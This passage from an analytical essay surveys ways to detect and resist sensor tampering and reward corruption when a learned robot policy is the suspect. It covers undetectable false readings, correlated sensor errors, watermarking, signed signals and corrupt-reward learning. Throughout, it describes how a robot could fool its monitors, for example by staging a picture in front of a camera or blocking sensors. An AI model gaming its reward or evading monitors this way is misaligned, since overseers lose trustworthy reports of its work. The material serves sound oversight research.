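Five sensors do not always give this much protection. If three of them measure position and two measure only speed, losing the three position sensors leaves the position unknown. The monitor can still recover the position after losing any two sensors, so θ is 2 and it can correct only one corruption. Fawzi and colleagues prove that "almost all" systems reach the maximum, which is two corrections for five sensors, but their result concerns matrices with arbitrary entries, and real sensors often measure one quantity and ignore another.

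Finding the corrupted sensors can also take a lot of computation. The most reliable method is to find the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, but no known algorithm does this quickly for every system. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of corrupted sensors. For five sensors measuring one position, this gives the median reading, which is correct if at most two readings are false.

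Noise makes false readings harder to expose because even uncorrupted sensors no longer agree exactly. Mishra and colleagues run a separate Kalman filter on each set of sensors that could be the uncorrupted ones, and look for a filter whose residuals stay normal over a long period. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them corrupted, they ran 10 filters, one for each set of three, and only the filter that used the three uncorrupted sensors passed. The corruption was random, so the test was easier than one with carefully chosen false readings. The number of possible sets also grows quickly, reaching 3,003 for 15 sensors with five corrupted, although a more efficient search was about 10 times faster.

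Later work extends the theory beyond linear systems. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the 2s condition for a class of nonlinear systems. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) considers every state that is plausible given the readings, rather than settling on one. A reward program could likewise give the reward only if the part is seated in all the plausible states. With readings of 80, 80, 95, 95 and 95 and up to three corrupted sensors, both 80 and 95 are plausible, so the program would give the reward only if both counted as success.

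*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports that, under additional conditions, a monitor can recover the state even when half or more of the sensors are corrupted. This can be consistent with the 2s limit, which covers the worst case. For example, if three corrupted sensors read 91, 95 and 99 while two sound ones read 80, then 80 is the only reading that two sensors share. Three false readings that agree are much more damaging, and at the bench a single object in front of several cameras could produce them.

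### What changes when the arm is the attacker

The theory takes the number of corrupted sensors, s, as given. For an outside attacker, engineers can estimate s from how hard each sensor is to reach. A robot may affect several sensors with one movement, so s should count the sensors its arm can affect, not the separate acts of tampering that seem likely.

Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same while the monitor collects its readings because, they argue, an attacker needs a long time to take control of a sensor. But a robot arm might block one camera and then another within a few seconds. The theorem still applies if s includes every sensor the arm affects during that period, but it may then require more sensors than the bench has.

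The monitor also needs the commands sent to the motors. These are easier to obtain at the bench than in a remote attack, provided that the monitor reads them at the motors and not from a log that the robot's software could change. Fawzi and colleagues extend some of their results to corrupted motors.

They also show that engineers can choose how a machine responds to its sensors so that a monitor can correct as many corrupted readings as possible, with almost no loss of control over the machine's stability. This requires a local controller with access to uncorrupted readings. Engineers mostly give up that choice when they use a learned policy, because training selects the robot's responses according to the reward they produce.

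### False readings that look healthy

Some corruptions produce exactly the readings that a healthy system could produce. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a precise condition for this. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t when the system starts in state x and suffers the corruption u. The corruption is undetectable if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, for which

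y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

If a corrupted system and a healthy one, possibly starting from different states, always produce the same sensor readings, a monitor that sees only those readings must classify both the same way. It will either miss the corruption or raise a false alarm about the healthy system. A more powerful algorithm can't help, because the readings contain no information that distinguishes the two systems.

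In the simplest example, the bench has only one camera, and a good enough picture of a properly seated part produces the same image as the part itself. The monitor needs a sensor whose readings would differ between the two cases.

Checking how readings change over time can also help expose a false one. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare monitors that check each moment separately with monitors that use a model of how the system moves. An image of a seated part is plausible by itself, but not if the arm was on the other side of the bench a moment earlier. To evade the second kind of monitor, a false reading has to fit the whole sequence, so undetectable corruptions are much rarer.

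They also prove that a monitor can fail to identify which k components are corrupted if and only if some undetectable corruption affects at most 2k components. This is the same doubling as in the five-sensor example. Noise doesn't remove undetectable corruptions, and it lets small corruptions pass as ordinary error. In their model, even injecting test signals leaves the worst cases undetectable.

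The attacker in these proofs knows the system's design and its full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. No trained robot is in this position, although one might still find such a corruption by trial and error. The theorem shows what corruption is possible, but not how likely a robot is to find it. The model also lets the attacker interfere with the machine's motion and its readings at the same time, which suits a robot whose arm affects both.

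The condition is most useful to designers before the robot starts work. They can list the sensors the arm could affect and check whether the remaining ones would still distinguish a seated part from an empty slot.

### Several cameras, one witness

Adding cameras helps little if they all share a weakness. Suppose three cameras look down at the slot from almost the same place. One picture could cover all three, and a convincing imitation of the part in the slot could produce the same false reading without covering any. The three readings would match, but together they would provide little more evidence than a single camera's reading.

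Safety engineers call such a shared weakness a *common cause*. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the problem in image-recognition programs doing the same task. The programs' errors had a correlation of close to 0.60 even when the programs had different designs and separate training data.

Suppose that each of two programs makes a mistake on 1% of images. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of images. With a correlation of 0.6, the figure is

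0.01² + 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%, which is about 60 times as high.

Gottschalk and colleagues found that giving the programs different views of the same object reduced the correlation between their errors but did not remove it. Special training could reduce it to zero, but the individual programs then became less accurate. The experiments used small pictures of letters, digits and everyday objects, so the exact figures may not apply to robots. The errors were also accidental, whereas a robot that learns from reward will repeat whatever fools all its cameras at once, which could make the cameras' errors more correlated than these experiments suggest.

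Cameras in different places are harder to fool at the same time, because an object that blocks one view may leave another clear. Distance between receivers can also help expose false satellite-positioning signals. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for small differences in how one false transmitter affects drones in different places. In simulation, its measure of detectability was about 123 times as high for a 300-metre swarm as for a 90-metre one. The measure fell with the square of the distance to the transmitter.

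Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer weaknesses. At the bench, a scale under the slot would measure a part's weight, which a picture in front of the camera wouldn't change. The scale can't detect whether the part sits square, so it can contradict a false success but can't replace the camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reports that car sensors also have different strengths. Cameras are best at recognising objects but are sensitive to light and weather. Lidar measures shape accurately, and radar measures distance and speed and works well in darkness and rain.

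Using different types of sensors reduces common causes of failure but does not eliminate them, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also concludes. Possenti and colleagues list several faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike, including wrong timestamps, lost data and errors in the recorded sensor positions. Three different sensors also share a weakness if they send their data through the same faulty program.

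Each new type of sensor also brings its own faults. Possenti and colleagues built a toolkit that simulates 94 fault symptoms (41 in cameras, 27 in lidar and 26 in radar). Vibration and heat can shift sensors out of alignment, so two accurate sensors may place the same object in different spots. A monitor could flag this mismatch as tampering. Raising the threshold enough to avoid the false alarm would also let more real tampering through.

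Sensors are harder to choose when the robot's arm can affect their readings. A scale and a camera provide separate evidence only if no single movement can make both indicate success when the part is not in place. Designers might put one sensor where the arm cannot affect it, which would also remove any incentive to tamper with that sensor.

### Tests on vehicles and drones

Most systems that combine sensors are designed to keep working when one fails rather than to detect the failure. Possenti and colleagues note that sensor fusion can hide a fault without identifying the sensor responsible. A robot that ignores an odd reading may carry on safely, but its engineers need a record of the disagreement to investigate tampering.

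Even when sensors are known to disagree, it may be unclear which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that attacks on the camera did much more damage to a combined system than the radar attacks it tested. It recommends comparing the two sensors, and checking their recent history when the current readings aren't enough to identify the false one. The paper only proposes these checks, leaving their accuracy, delay and computing load to future studies.

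Comparing sensors doesn't expose false readings that agree with each other. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), coordinated false camera and lidar data made a perception program detect a nonexistent object in 342 of 400 attempts (85.5%).

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, report both detection and false-alarm rates for simulated drones. Drones in a swarm can compare their satellite positions with radio measurements of the distances between them. This exposes a false position on one drone, but not a false shift c that affects every drone equally. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the reported positions of two drones, then

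(zᵢ + c) − (zⱼ + c) = zᵢ − zⱼ.

A shift that moves two positions equally cancels out of the distance between them, so the distance looks right. A published detector that relied on distances flagged such shifts only 1.7% of the time, less often than random alarms at its 5% false-alarm rate would have.

Park and Yoo also tested a residual monitor that compared each drone's satellite readings with predictions from its onboard navigation filter. It detected the shift in all 20 runs at each speed they tested, while the autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm. The monitor raised a false alarm in one of 10 runs without an attack. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The monitor analysed the flights afterwards, so the result doesn't show how quickly it would raise an alarm during flight.

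After an alarm, the drones still need a way to find their positions, so Park and Yoo gave some of them a position reference that didn't rely on satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. Combining these references with the measured distances located the other drones with a median error of 0.39 m, while the satellite positions were off by about 10 m.

A reference that drifted slowly could hide a slow false shift from a monitor that checked each moment separately, though monitors that tracked changes over time still caught the shift. Failures with a common cause did more damage, reducing detection from 100% to 17% when the references could fail together at a rate of 10%.

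Park and Yoo assume that the attacker controls the satellite signals, while the distance measurements, the communication links and most of the references are trustworthy. The controller of a drone that earned reward for its reported position probably couldn't imitate a satellite, but it would decide where the drone flew and therefore which landmarks its camera could see. In the simulations, the camera reference was accurate to about 6 cm within a range of roughly 4 m and unreliable beyond it. A reward program that relied on such a reference would need to treat a missing reference as a failed check, since otherwise the drone could earn unchecked reward by leaving the area.

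## Can sensors be tested or authenticated when the agent controls the robot?

Engineers can test a sensor by making a secret random change and checking that its readings respond, or they can authenticate its data with a digital signature. When the agent controls the robot, both methods can work only if something outside the agent's control makes the change, keeps the secret and checks the result. Most published versions assume an outside attacker and a trusted controller, so engineers would have to adapt them for an agent that might tamper with the robot's sensors.

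### Testing a sensor with silence

If an active sensor, such as radar, stops sending out its signal, the returning signal should die away. PyCRA, short for "physical challenge-response authentication", turns this into a test by silencing the sensor at random moments and treating any signal that persists as false. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, extend a version they first published in 2015. They write the transmitted signal as

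B(t) = u(t)·A(t)

where A(t) is the sensor's normal signal and u(t) switches between 1 and 0 at times that only the sensor knows.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, so PyCRA uses a model of the sensor to predict how it will fade and raises an alarm if the signal measured during the silence differs too much from the prediction. An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting too, but no physical transmitter stops instantly, and the attacker can't stop in advance because the timing is random.

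Shoukry and colleagues tested the method on a magnetic encoder, a sensor that measures how fast a gear or wheel turns. In more than 30 experiments, it detected false signals accurately as long as the attacker's equipment took more than a fraction of a millisecond to switch off. Suitable equipment on the market was slower than that. Working out the true speed during an attack was harder and required the attacker's equipment to be slower than detection did.

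Repeating the test makes an attack harder to hide. If an attacker has a probability α of making a revealing mistake in each test, the chance of detection within K tests is at least

1 − (1 − α)^K.

With a 1% chance of a mistake, 100 tests would catch the attacker at least 63% of the time.

PyCRA's threat model assumes that attackers can send signals from a distance but cannot touch the sensor or change its software. They may know how PyCRA works and have unlimited computing power. The model also assumes that both the sensor and the object it measures are trustworthy. Shoukry and colleagues defend the assumption about the object by noting that an aircraft engine or a patient's heart is usually hard to alter unnoticed.

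Later in 2016, Shin, Son and colleagues reported a fundamental weakness in PyCRA in *Sampling Race*. They bypassed PyCRA completely, in theory and in an experiment on a medical drop counter fitted with its test. They concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing active sensors existed at the time. This is a serious objection to PyCRA as a general solution, although a better design could still use the principle of testing a sensor at random moments.

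PyCRA also cannot authenticate an ordinary camera at the factory bench, because a camera is a passive sensor with no signal to switch off. An active sensor would be measuring an object that the robot is supposed to move, so engineers could not assume that the object was beyond the agent's control. The silence test can show that an echo is real, but not that it came from a properly seated part.

### Adding a secret movement to the commands

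*Dynamic watermarking* tests sensors by adding small, secret random movements to a machine's commands. Accurate readings must then show traces of those movements. Mo and Sinopoli proposed the idea in 2009 as a defence against replay attacks, in which an attacker substitutes old readings for current ones. Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) gives the example of Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack.

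Suppose that a monitor predicts each reading from the previous one and the full command, including the secret movement. Let eₙ be the secret movement at step n and rₙ₊₁ the residual in the next reading. In its simplest form, the correlation test checks whether

(1/N) Σ rₙ₊₁·eₙ ≈ 0

over N steps. If the readings are accurate, the prediction already accounts for the secret movement, and the residual contains only unrelated random disturbances. If the readings show no trace of the movement, they come out too low after a positive movement and too high after a negative one, which makes the average negative.

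For example, suppose the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 mm and the secret movements have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. Readings without the trace would average about −0.5², or −0.25. After 100 steps, accurate readings would average within about 0.05 of zero, so the monitor could easily distinguish the two. Halving the secret movements would disturb the robot's work less, but the monitor would need 400 steps to distinguish them as reliably.

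Satchidanandan and Kumar reach the same condition by checking two variances. Let σ² be the variance of the ordinary disturbances, σₑ² the variance of the secret movements and b the effect of a command on the reading. The residual r should have variance σ². If the monitor leaves the secret movement out of its prediction, the residual becomes r + be, which should have variance σ² + b²σₑ². Since

(r + be)² = r² + 2b·re + b²e²,

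both variances can be right only if the average of re is zero.

They prove that false readings can pass both checks only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero. This holds even if an attacker controls every sensor. The attacker can observe the secret movements and the random disturbances only as a sum, so it cannot change one without changing the other. But because the result is about an average over unlimited time, it doesn't guarantee that any single reading is true, and at the bench a reward depends on a single image.

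The theorem also requires a trustworthy actuator, the part that moves the machine. It must follow the control rule, add the secret movements and keep their values private, though their statistical distribution can be public. Satchidanandan and Kumar further assume a secure communications network and a machine whose response to commands is linear and known.

### Watermarks on real and simulated robots

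Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, tested watermarking on a wheeled Segway robot following a path. In one attack, they replaced the robot's position and speed readings with invented ones with the same statistics as normal readings. They compared the watermark test with three standard residual monitors, setting each to a false-alarm rate of 1%, 3% or 5%.

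The standard monitors raised an alarm on at most 3% of the time steps under attack, no more often than expected from their false-alarm rates. The watermark test raised an alarm on 95% to 100% of them. All four methods detected a cruder attack that added random noise to the readings.

The watermark roughly doubled the robot's average position error, from 2.6 cm to 5.1 cm. Porter and colleagues say that this did not hinder the robot's lane following, but an extra 2.5 cm would ruin most attempts to fit a part into a slot. A bench robot would need much smaller secret movements and therefore more readings for each test. It could also pause these movements during the final insertion, but the readings taken then would go untested.

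In a separate hardware trial, *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) used a one-tenth-scale rover on a 38.8-metre track. The watermark test detected replayed readings even as the rover turned and changed speed, which makes its response to commands harder to predict.

Camera images are harder to test because no simple equation describes how a movement changes thousands of pixels. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers would change after a command. Their monitor compares the prediction with the numbers computed from the next images.

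They tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. When an attacker replaced the live images with recorded ones, the monitor detected the replay in 29 of 30 attempts with the watermark, typically after 1.2 seconds, and in none without it. It also raised false alarms in six of 30 attempts without an attack. At that rate, if every alarm meant withholding reward, the robot at the bench would lose about a fifth of its rewards even if it hadn't tampered with its sensors. With so few attempts, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%.

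Detection also allowed a backup controller to stop the arm. In a separate test, the arm came within 3 cm of the person in 20 of 30 replay attacks without this backup and in none with it. The backup ignores the camera and uses measurements from the arm itself, so the researchers have to trust both those measurements and the backup controller. They also assume the attacker cannot observe the secret movements.

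This arrangement is closer than the Segway's to what a suspect robot would need, because a learned policy produces the commands and a separate component adds the watermark. But the researchers added the watermark only after training the policy, so their results don't show how a policy would behave if it learned with the watermark in place and received more reward whenever the monitor raised no alarm.

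The test also requires the robot's movements to affect the sensor's readings. A camera on the robot's head meets this condition because its view shifts when the head moves. A fixed camera that sees only the slot might not show the arm's movements once the arm has withdrawn, which would leave nothing to check.

### Signed satellite signals

A digital signature lets a receiver check where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The sender computes the signature with a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a public key that cannot be used to create signatures.

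Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, now authenticates its navigation messages in this general way, through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, the authentication data occupy previously reserved parts of the signal, so they don't reduce the performance of ordinary navigation.

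OSNMA has been operational since 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The Centre says that the service lets receivers identify unauthenticated navigation data, but does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. Before the service launched, the European Space Agency (ESA) took receivers to an outdoor test campaign in Norway. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that they distinguished authentic messages from maliciously altered ones.

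The signature covers the content of a message but not its arrival time, so a receiver can calculate a wrong position even if every message is genuine. A second service, the Signal Authentication Service, will authenticate the distance measurement too. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that internal testing with encrypted satellite signals began on 3 December 2025. In July 2026, the Centre still described the service as a future development.

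Private companies are working on the same problem. *World's First Authenticated Satellite Pseudorange from Orbit* (2025) describes a signal that the company Xona transmitted from orbit in July 2025, with a watermark in the part used to measure distance. Researchers verified the watermark in a recording and used it to distinguish the real signal from simulated false ones, but they did not test it against a live attack.

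Services that sign satellite signals protect against an outsider who forges a signal without the secret key. They depend on the satellite operator to guard the key and on the receiver to check signatures correctly. If a drone's own controller might tamper with the result, the receiver must not be a program the controller can change, and it must send its result directly to the reward program.

OSNMA is already used where the person with a motive to cheat controls the vehicle. Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph with OSNMA. The tachograph records driving and rest times, and ESA expects authentication to make it harder for drivers to evade legal limits on those times by falsifying the satellite signal. The driver chooses where the truck goes but has no authority over the tachograph. A robot's reward process would need roughly the same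 arrangement, with the agent controlling the robot but not the sensors that record what it does.

### A genuine picture of a staged scene

Engineers could protect the bench camera in a similar way. A chip inside the camera would sign each image and the time it was taken, and the reward program would reject any image with a missing, invalid or outdated signature. This would prevent the robot's software from replacing an image on its way to the reward program.

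The secret key would also need physical protection. Tamper-evident hardware reveals that someone has opened a device, and some designs erase the key when this happens. Shoukry and colleagues note that methods of tamper-proof packaging already exist and that cars can already detect whether their sensors are properly connected.

However, a signature shows only which camera produced an image and that nobody has altered the image since. If the robot puts a picture of a seated part in front of the lens, the camera will sign its image of the picture, and the signature will be valid. The same is true of any scene arranged to look like success. Shoukry and colleagues note more generally that digital security cannot repair a signal that was already false when the sensor converted it into data.

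Signed images are still useful because they rule out the software routes to a false reward. To rule out a staged scene, engineers need evidence from something other than the camera. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) similarly recommends verifying an industrial robot's behaviour with independent physical evidence instead of relying only on data from its network. It describes methods that compare a robot's reported data with separate measurements of its motion or energy use. Energy use might reveal that a robot never pushed a part into the slot, but it couldn't confirm that the part sat square.

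### When the controller is the suspect

Each method loses a different assumption when the suspect is the robot's own learned policy instead of an outsider:

| Method | Assumption that fails | What engineers would have to trust instead |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge and response | The suspect cannot alter the measured object | A sensor with private timing, and separate evidence about the object |
| Dynamic watermarking | The controller adds the secret movements and runs the test | A separate motor controller and monitor |
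| Signed satellite signals | The receiver's user wants the true position | A sealed receiver connected directly to the reward program |
| Signed camera images | The suspect cannot arrange the scene | A sealed camera, and separate evidence about the scene |

In many robots, the learned policy sends its commands to a simpler program that drives the motors. For watermarking, this program could serve as the trusted component and add the secret movements. Hiding these movements from the policy would be harder than hiding them from an outside attacker, because the policy receives readings from the body they disturb. Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem would apply only to the extent that the movements stayed secret.

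The monitor could also use a sensor outside the robot. In a field test on an airfield, researchers added random variations, called a watermark, to a self-driving car's braking while a roadside radar recorded the speeds of that car and a human-driven one. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) reports that the watermark correctly identified the self-driving car. The test was designed to match each car to its network address, not to detect tampering, but it shows that a watermark can be picked up by an external instrument whose measurements the vehicle's software does not control.

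With each of these changes, engineers still have to trust something, but it is a small component with one fixed job, which they can inspect much more thoroughly than a large learned policy. I think this is an improvement, as long as the component is not trained on a reward that the policy can affect. In Parameshwaran and colleagues' system, for instance, a second learned policy sets the size of the secret movements, and part of that policy's reward depends on how confident the detector is, whether or not the detector is right.

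### Independent safety sensors

Factories already use sensors that the robot's main program doesn't control. A common example is a light curtain, a row of light beams around a robot's work area. When a person breaks a beam, a separate safety circuit stops the robot, whatever its program is doing.

The main standards behind such equipment deal with accidents. Feng and colleagues trace them from IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, which aim to prevent harm from hardware failures and software faults, to ISO/TS 15066, which limits the force and pressure a robot may apply to a person working beside it. They recommend adding hardware safeguards that can block a learned policy's unsafe commands while the robot runs. Their survey treats accidental faults and deliberate attacks together because either could cause the same false lidar reading.

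These standards provide a model for keeping a sensor independent, but the sensors they cover detect danger to people rather than task completion. A light curtain, for example, would not detect that the robot had left a slot empty.

Safety sensors can also affect reward indirectly. When a light curtain stops a robot, the robot loses time it could have spent seating parts, so it might gain reward by keeping the curtain from triggering, much as the robot in Armstrong's grid gained reward by blocking its camera. Engineers therefore need to protect safety sensors from the robot even if no reward program reads them.

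### Where to put the sensor

Moving a sensor out of the robot's reach makes the sensor harder to damage, cover or turn. But if the robot then steers by a different sensor, it has less incentive to keep the first one accurate, as Everitt and colleagues showed by comparing shared and separate sensors.

A camera cannot be fully isolated from the robot because it needs a clear view of the work. Engineers can bolt it to the ceiling in a sealed case, out of the robot's reach, but the robot can still change what the camera sees by moving things around on the bench. Distance therefore protects the camera against some kinds of tampering but leaves the robot with less reason to avoid the others.

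A scale under the slot has the opposite problem, since a staged picture doesn't affect it but the arm can reach it. Engineers should therefore consider everything that can change a sensor's reading, not just its distance from the arm.

The rules for giving reward can restore some of the lost incentive. If the reward program treats a missing or blocked view as a failure, the robot has a reason to keep the separate camera's view clear, but not to keep its image accurate. The program could also require the robot's own camera and the separate one to agree. To get a false success, the robot would then have to falsify the camera it steers by as well, losing the information it provides. This deterrent works only while the robot still needs to see, and both cameras could show the same staged scene.

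## Can a learning system tell false readings from true ones?

A learning system can tell false readings from true ones only if it has information that the tampering did not affect. It might get this from feedback gathered elsewhere, its own model of the world, what it learned before it could tamper, or examples that people have checked.

### When any reward might be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out what an agent can learn when its rewards may be false. Their model, which later became the basis of REALab, is the *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*:

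(S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C).

S, A and R are the possible states, actions and rewards, and T gives the probability of moving from one state to another. Ṙ is the true reward function, and C is the corruption function. In state s, the agent observes

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, and the robot learns that it gets the maximum reward whenever it stands there. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen.

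One measure of an agent's performance is its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the real situation from the start. If the true rewards and the corruption could take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Learning fails because two worlds with opposite true rewards can look identical to the agent. Any set of true rewards between 0 and 1 can be reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, and some corruption function will make the reversed world produce exactly the same observations as the original. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. The house robot may suspect that its shower reward is false, but its reward for baking a cake could be false too.

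The researchers then made the problem easier by assuming that some states are known to be safe, that at most q of the others are corrupt, that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. Even so, an idealised agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. So can an idealised agent that uses observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects.

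The second agent cannot learn which states are corrupt, although it seems safer. It ends up preferring whichever observed reward best indicates a high true reward according to its starting beliefs, and the state that offers this reward may be corrupt.

### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts a state with a falsely high reward. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in one state can also learn the reward of another. (Decoupled approval, a later method, instead separates the action an agent takes from the action a supervisor rates.)

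Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt:

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 gives 0 | State 2 gives 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 gives 0, state 2 gives 1 | State 1 gives 0, state 2 gives 1 | (0, 1) |

Either observation could be false with ordinary feedback, but with decoupled feedback the observations from the two states agree, and they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

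Everitt and colleagues prove that the second idealised agent's average regret falls to zero if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. At most q of those states are corrupt, so most of the observations are correct. The same need for a correct majority limits how many false sensors a monitor can correct, but here a single agent collects the observations by moving between states.

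They consider several sources of such feedback. Stories about what people value can describe almost any situation, and an agent can receive them in many places. A person can carefully evaluate a past situation once the robot is back in the laboratory, where its sensors are known to work. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent infers the reward from an expert's actions, is less reliable because those actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one of their examples, the agent stays forever in a state where it misperceives the person's actions, and that state provides the only evidence about which of two states the person prefers.

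A technician could take some of the finished parts from the factory bench to another room and inspect them. If 10% of the recorded successes are false and the technician checks 50 at random, the chance of finding no false ones is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The technician would almost certainly learn that some recorded successes were false, but not which of the unchecked ones were.

The theorem's limit of q corrupt states may not hold for a robot that makes lasting changes. If the robot leaves a picture in front of its lens, the camera shows a false image in every later state, and the number of corrupt states could far exceed q. The technician's inspection would still be useful because it doesn't depend on the camera.

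### Choosing at random among good options

If an agent has no other source of feedback, *quantilisation* can limit the harm from false rewards. A quantilising agent chooses at random among options that look good enough, instead of always taking the one that looks best. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

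Suppose there are 1,000 states and one of them is corrupt. The best threshold under their assumptions is

δ = 1 − √(1/1,000) ≈ 0.968.

If at least 3.2% of the states, or about 32, have a true reward of at least 0.968, the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state. Any other state on its list gives it at least 0.968. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Under the same conditions, an agent that always picks the highest observed reward could have a regret close to 1.

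Another test used a small grid where one corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while several others had a true reward of 0.9. Over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of only 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged nearly the same observed reward, 0.915, but a true reward of 0.765. Its true reward varied a lot between runs, probably because it sometimes picked the corrupt square and stayed there.

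Occasional random moves don't give the same protection. An agent that usually took the best-looking action but sometimes took others averaged a true reward of only 0.111, because it kept returning to the corrupt square.

Quantilisation doesn't identify false readings, and it works only if the ways to get a high reward without tampering greatly outnumber the ways to get one by tampering. At the bench, there may be one correct position for the part and dozens of places to hold a picture of it. A robot that chose at random among the actions that scored 1 would then tamper most of the time.

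### Rewarding beliefs instead of readings

A sensor reading is evidence about the world, so designers could reward an agent for what it concludes from all its evidence rather than for the reading itself. Hibbard proposed this in 2012 as a response to the delusion box. The agent learns a model of its environment and then calculates its reward from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to judging that his dogs are happy while they are out of sight in the kitchen. He relies on what he believes about the dogs, and fooling his own eyes would not make them happier.

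In his first worked example, the world has three hidden on/off variables that go through a repeating sequence, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent can observe two of the variables and earns reward for guessing the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, which makes this a small delusion box. The agent's expected reward for a guess is

P(guess is right | everything observed and done so far).

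Overwriting an observation deprives the agent of information without raising this probability, because the agent's model accounts for the overwriting. After 100 steps without a real observation, the chance that no disruption has occurred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the agent's guesses become less reliable. Hibbard proves that the agent will leave the box alone.

This depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing, though it wouldn't gain from false observations either. Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this by example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to describe what they value before the agent has learned its model, and their description may not match anything in that model.

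Everitt and colleagues examined the idea more generally in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. They calculate the reward from the agent's *belief state*, the summary of past observations and actions that it uses to predict its next observation. They found that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model if the reward function is fixed, the model is private to the agent, and the agent plans as though it will always use its current model.

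The last condition matters because two models can represent the same belief differently. The original model might represent 90% confidence that the part is seated with the numbers (0.9, 0.1), while an updated model might use (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the original model would then reward the opposite behaviour after the update. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to prevent the update, even if the update made its predictions more accurate.

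The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has done its task. In the grid where an agent can add fake diamonds to its view, it can also clear them away and see the real diamond again. Keeping track of the real diamond therefore helps a model predict future observations. At the bench, a badly seated part might fall out when the robot later lifts the assembly. If the robot's observations never depended on whether the part was seated properly, its beliefs might contain no information about this.

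A reward function can give the wrong reward even when the agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose a robot puts a picture of a full slot in front of its lens, and its belief state represents both the empty slot and the image. If engineers developed the reward function using examples in which the slot and the image always matched, the function might respond to the part of the belief state that represents the image and reward the robot for the picture. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with no reason to alter its predictive model will keep a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs, so engineers could at least in principle learn to interpret those beliefs.

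### Testing an experience before learning from it

Another approach is to judge new rewards by what the agent learned earlier. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that predicts, before it acts, both the reward its sensor will report and the reward the resulting state deserves according to its current beliefs about the task. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree.

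If the bench robot plans to cover its lens with a picture, it might predict a reported reward of 1 with near certainty but only a 10% chance that an empty slot deserves that reward. The rule would forbid the action because the two predictions disagree, so nobody would have to list the ways to fool a camera. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and how to build two sets of predictions that agree whenever the sensor reports correctly remains an open question.

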